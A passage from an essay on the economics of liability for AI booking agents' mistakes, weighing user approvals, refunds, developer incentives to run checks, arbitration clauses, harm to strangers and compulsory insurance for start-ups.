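| Agent with approvals | $7.50 | 0.5% of $200, or $1 | $8.50 |
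| Agent, hands-off | $1 | $200 × error rate | $1 + $200 × error rate |

The two totals are equal when the error rate is 3.75%. If the refund covered three-quarters of each loss, the break-even rate would be 7%. With a full refund, the user would never want to spend time on approvals, however often the agent went wrong.

But the refund doesn't reduce the total cost of a mistake. At an error rate of 3%, a user who gets half back pays $7 on average for a hands-off booking and $8.50 for one with approvals, so they choose hands-off. That choice saves the user $1.50 per booking, but whoever funds the refund pays $6 instead of $1, so the total cost is $13 rather than $9.50.

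The developer's incentive to prevent errors therefore depends heavily on who funds the refunds. Suppose the developer could cut the error rate from 3% to 1% by running extra checks, which cost $3 per booking. Users can't tell a careful agent from a careless one, so they won't pay more for the checks. If a card company funds the refunds, the developer saves nothing by running the checks. If the developer funds them, the checks save it $4 per booking, which is more than they cost, so it has a reason to run them. A hands-off booking then costs $8, made up of $1 of the user's time, $4 in expected losses and $3 for the checks, compared with $9.50 for a booking with approvals.

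A developer that pays for half of each loss still does too little to prevent losses. It wouldn't spend $5 on checks that prevent $8 of losses, because it would save only $4. Making it pay for the whole loss would fix this, but users would then have no reason to give clear instructions or to read what they approve. As a compromise, the developer could give a full refund when the agent breaks a recorded instruction, and a partial refund or none when the agent makes a poor choice about something the user left open.

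The developer may also pass the cost on to users. If it added the expected refunds to the price of each kind of booking, the user would again pay for the full losses, and the break-even rate would return to about 2.1%. Users could at least learn something about the risk from a higher price for hands-off use.

A card company can put similar pressure on developers without a change in the law. American Express decides which agents its cover applies to, so it could stop covering an agent that makes too many mistakes, or charge the agent's developer more. If it only pays the claims, its offer mostly encourages people to check less.

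### Losses that never reach a court

The calculation assumes that people claim every loss. If only one in ten users asks for the refund, the $3 checks save the developer 40 cents instead of $4, so it has no financial reason to run them. Many losses are also too small to pursue. A user whose agent picked a fare that was $15 too expensive may not notice, and won't spend 40 minutes arguing about it if they do. A million such bookings would cost users $15 million.

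Courts can combine small claims into a class action, but companies often rule this out in their contracts. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to arbitration and has customers waive class actions. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) also has an arbitration clause. An agent could make small claims worth pursuing by doing the paperwork, though Meta has little reason to make Muse good at filing claims against the company. Automatic refunds based on the payment record would work better, at least when the agent broke a clear instruction.

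Most of these protections also don't cover strangers. The man who drove to Matt Robb's house to buy a keyboard had no contract with Meta and no card payment to dispute. US courts are generally reluctant to award damages for carelessness that makes a stranger lose only time or money. A payment check wouldn't have stopped the message that sent him there either. In the earlier latitude model, moving losses from users to developers doesn't reduce the excess caused by harm to strangers, because users and developers together still bear the same share of that harm.

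Regulators can fill part of this gap, since they don't have to wait for each victim to sue. After a handful of complaints, a data protection authority can investigate how an agent gives out home addresses. A large enough fine would also give the developer a reason to care about people who aren't its customers, provided somebody had reported the problem.

Finally, some developers couldn't pay the full damages if they lost in court. Suppose a start-up has $5 million, and there is a 1% chance that a bad update will cause its agents to lose $100 million of other people's money. The expected harm is $1 million, but the start-up can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50,000. It would turn down a $200,000 fix that prevented the problem. Losses larger than a developer's assets are more likely with agents than with human assistants, because one update can introduce the same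 mistake into thousands of accounts overnight.

Users run OpenClaw themselves, so there may be no company to sue. A user who gives it a bank password takes on nearly all the risk that the bank's terms describe.

Compulsory insurance would help with start-ups, as it does for licensed payment companies in Europe. The start-up in the example would have to pay a premium of at least $1 million, and it would add the $200,000 fix if its insurer lowered the premium for doing so. Insurers would want to know how often an agent goes wrong before they set a price, so developers would have to measure their agents' error rates and share them with the insurer. Insurance works less well for a new type of agent with no claims history, because the insurer would have to guess the risk, and a high guess could keep a careful small developer out of the market.
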